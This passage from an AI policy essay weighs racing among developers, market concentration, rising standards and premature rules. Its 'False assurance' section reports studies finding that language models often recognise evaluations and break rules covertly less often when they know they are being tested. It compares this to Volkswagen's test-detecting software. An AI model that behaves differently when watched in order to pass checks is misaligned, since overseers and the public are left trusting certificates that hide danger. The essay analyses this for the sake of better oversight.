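Even if a rule drove some developers out of the market, the rest might race less. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety reduces the chance that its arrival is a disaster. In the model, firms put a larger share of their resources into speed when more of them split the same industry total.

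A simpler game shows why. Suppose there are n equal developers, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its spending on speed. The winner's chance of causing a disaster equals the share of its budget that it spent on speed, and each developer cares only about winning safely. With more rivals, a developer can take more wins from them by going faster, and it puts fewer of its own at risk. In equilibrium, each spends (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget on speed. The chance of disaster is 44 percent with five developers, 40 percent with three and 33 percent with two, so going from five developers to three reduces the risk less than going from three to two.

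Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from racing. Suppose five developers race, each has a one in five chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. A safe win is worth 100, and every developer loses 30 in a disaster. Each developer expects to gain 10 from winning and lose 15 from disaster, a net loss of 5. If it drops out and the danger stays the same, it expects to lose 15. So it keeps racing, although everyone would be better off if nobody raced.

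UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This motive is different from capture, where a company wants rules that keep out rivals. Outsiders can't tell the two apart from a company's speeches, but they can look at the rules it asks for. A company that wants relief from the race should accept a rule that slows it down as much as its rivals.

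The effect of losing a developer also depends on what happens to its chips and staff. If the remaining developers take them over, each has more resources. In the model, this always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but it can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because firms can pursue both speed and safety. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. In the model, a public AI project that puts safety first can also help, because private firms may become more cautious in response.

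Having fewer developers could also make no difference to how far they push the technology. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms always go at least as far as a monopolist would. But both stop at the same point as a monopolist if each can see immediately when the other stops, and if a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits by the same percentage however advanced the firm's own technology is. In that case, better monitoring would limit development as much as a merger could.

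Competition does not always make companies hurry. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), some firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, and a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are more alike. If the latter holds for frontier models, a universal standard should specify the result developers have to achieve and let them choose the method.

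Concentration may improve safety, but it would also give the remaining companies more influence over governments and customers and make them harder for regulators to punish. Doctorow (2026), in *Regulating, fast and slow*, argues that competition and enforcement strengthen each other. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms were left. When prosecutors found three years later that one of them, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters, they settled for $456 million instead of indicting the firm, partly because they feared an indictment would leave only three. A regulator overseeing two frontier developers would face the same problem, because ordering one to withdraw its model could cut off millions of users and hand the market to the other.

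Market concentration is also a poor substitute for a common rule. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, going from three racing developers to two reduces the chance of catastrophe less than a third as much as a common limit on all three.

In the same model, complete openness would work as well as the common limit. If every developer immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, so none would gain by racing. In practice, developers would publish late and keep some work private, and what they did publish would help foreign rivals. Even so, the result complicates the argument that safety requires a few closed companies.

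### When the minimum becomes the maximum

A careful developer can win customers by doing more safety work than its rivals. Once a law sets a standard, every developer can call itself compliant, and customers may see less reason to pay for extra safety. A safety team that wants another month of testing also has to explain why the legal test isn't enough.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found in *A Fine Is a Price* that when some Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of being late. Companies may respond differently, but the finding is a reason to avoid small penalties where developers already feel some obligation to be careful.

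Car companies offer a closer parallel. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by American insurers, began testing what happens when a car's front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn the same rating. The test had made drivers safer, but several manufacturers had improved little beyond what it measured.

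A rising standard can reduce this problem. Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, uses the most energy-efficient product on the market to set a target that every manufacturer must meet some years later. The government expected refrigerators to become about 30 percent more efficient, but they improved by 55 percent. The same approach could work for safety frameworks, since developers could already improve theirs a lot by copying one another's best practices.

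Such a rule would give a developer that leads on safety a reason to publish its practices, since its rivals would then have to match them. The rule would work badly if developers agreed that none of them should go first. Keeping companies open to lawsuits, as Amodei and Mowshowitz both want, would give them a separate reason to exceed the minimum.

### False assurance

A weak test can do more harm than no test if people trust the result. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well during it, the test might catch only 20 percent of them. A model that passes would then have about an 8 percent chance of being dangerous, but its certificate would look the same.

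Language models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. The results imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one of each, would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Stronger models have appeared since. Recognising a test can make the results less reliable, because *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models broke rules covertly less often when they were aware of being tested.

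False assurance can worsen racing as well as hide its effects. Developers may speed up when they believe their models have become safer, and a misleading certificate would encourage this even when the models are not safe enough to justify it.

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. For AI, the equivalent is checking records of what models do in ordinary use, including use inside the company. Embedded evaluators could do this if they can choose the records themselves.

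### Rules written too early

A legislature may also require the wrong precautions because nobody yet knows which ones work. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures voluntarily, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on their long-term effectiveness as limited. If a 2024 law had required the quick biology tests Anthropic was using at the time, every developer might still be running them, even though Anthropic found that passing them no longer revealed much about the danger.

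Early rules can also delay benefits. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated that the requirement more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans. But the United States had largely escaped the disaster because one official at the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety.

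Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mostly on the size of the danger. Suppose a 60-day wait postpones medical advances that would have saved 1,000 lives a day. The wait leads to 60,000 deaths, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a disaster that kills everyone alive by more than about 1 in 135,000. If the worst plausible disaster would kill 100,000 people, the wait would have to make that disaster at least 60 percentage points less likely. People who disagree about how likely extinction is will therefore disagree about delays, even if they agree about the benefits of AI. Han and colleagues' models also showed the danger of restricting risk-taking that is useful.

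Supporters of early rules reply that governments can revise them. The record is mixed.

| Rule | Problem | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Designation of American rating agencies, 1975 | New agencies had no published way to qualify | Congress set criteria in 2006 |
| Basel bank capital rules, 1988 | Safe and risky company loans needed the same capital | Basel II, agreed in 2004 |
| European laboratory tests of car emissions | By 2011, the Commission's own researchers had found diesel cars far dirtier on the road | Road tests became binding for new models in 2017 |
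| American insurers' corner crash test, 2012 | In 2016, the insurers' institute found weak protection on the passenger's side | New rating in 2017 |

The fastest revision came from a private body that could change its test without a legislative vote or an international agreement. The slowest required an act of Congress and took 16 years, which is longer than large language models have existed. AI rules will need a revision process closer to the private body's.

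So far, governments have mostly been quick to loosen AI rules. New York weakened the RAISE Act and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems before either had applied. But the EU has added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December.

Some of the new laws allow for revision. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can make the changes. The European Commission can change the computing threshold in the AI Act without a new law. A legislature could go further by writing the duty to test into the statute and letting an agency change the required tests within weeks. Since companies would lobby that agency too, the law could let it tighten a test immediately but require public notice and published evidence before it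 loosens one.
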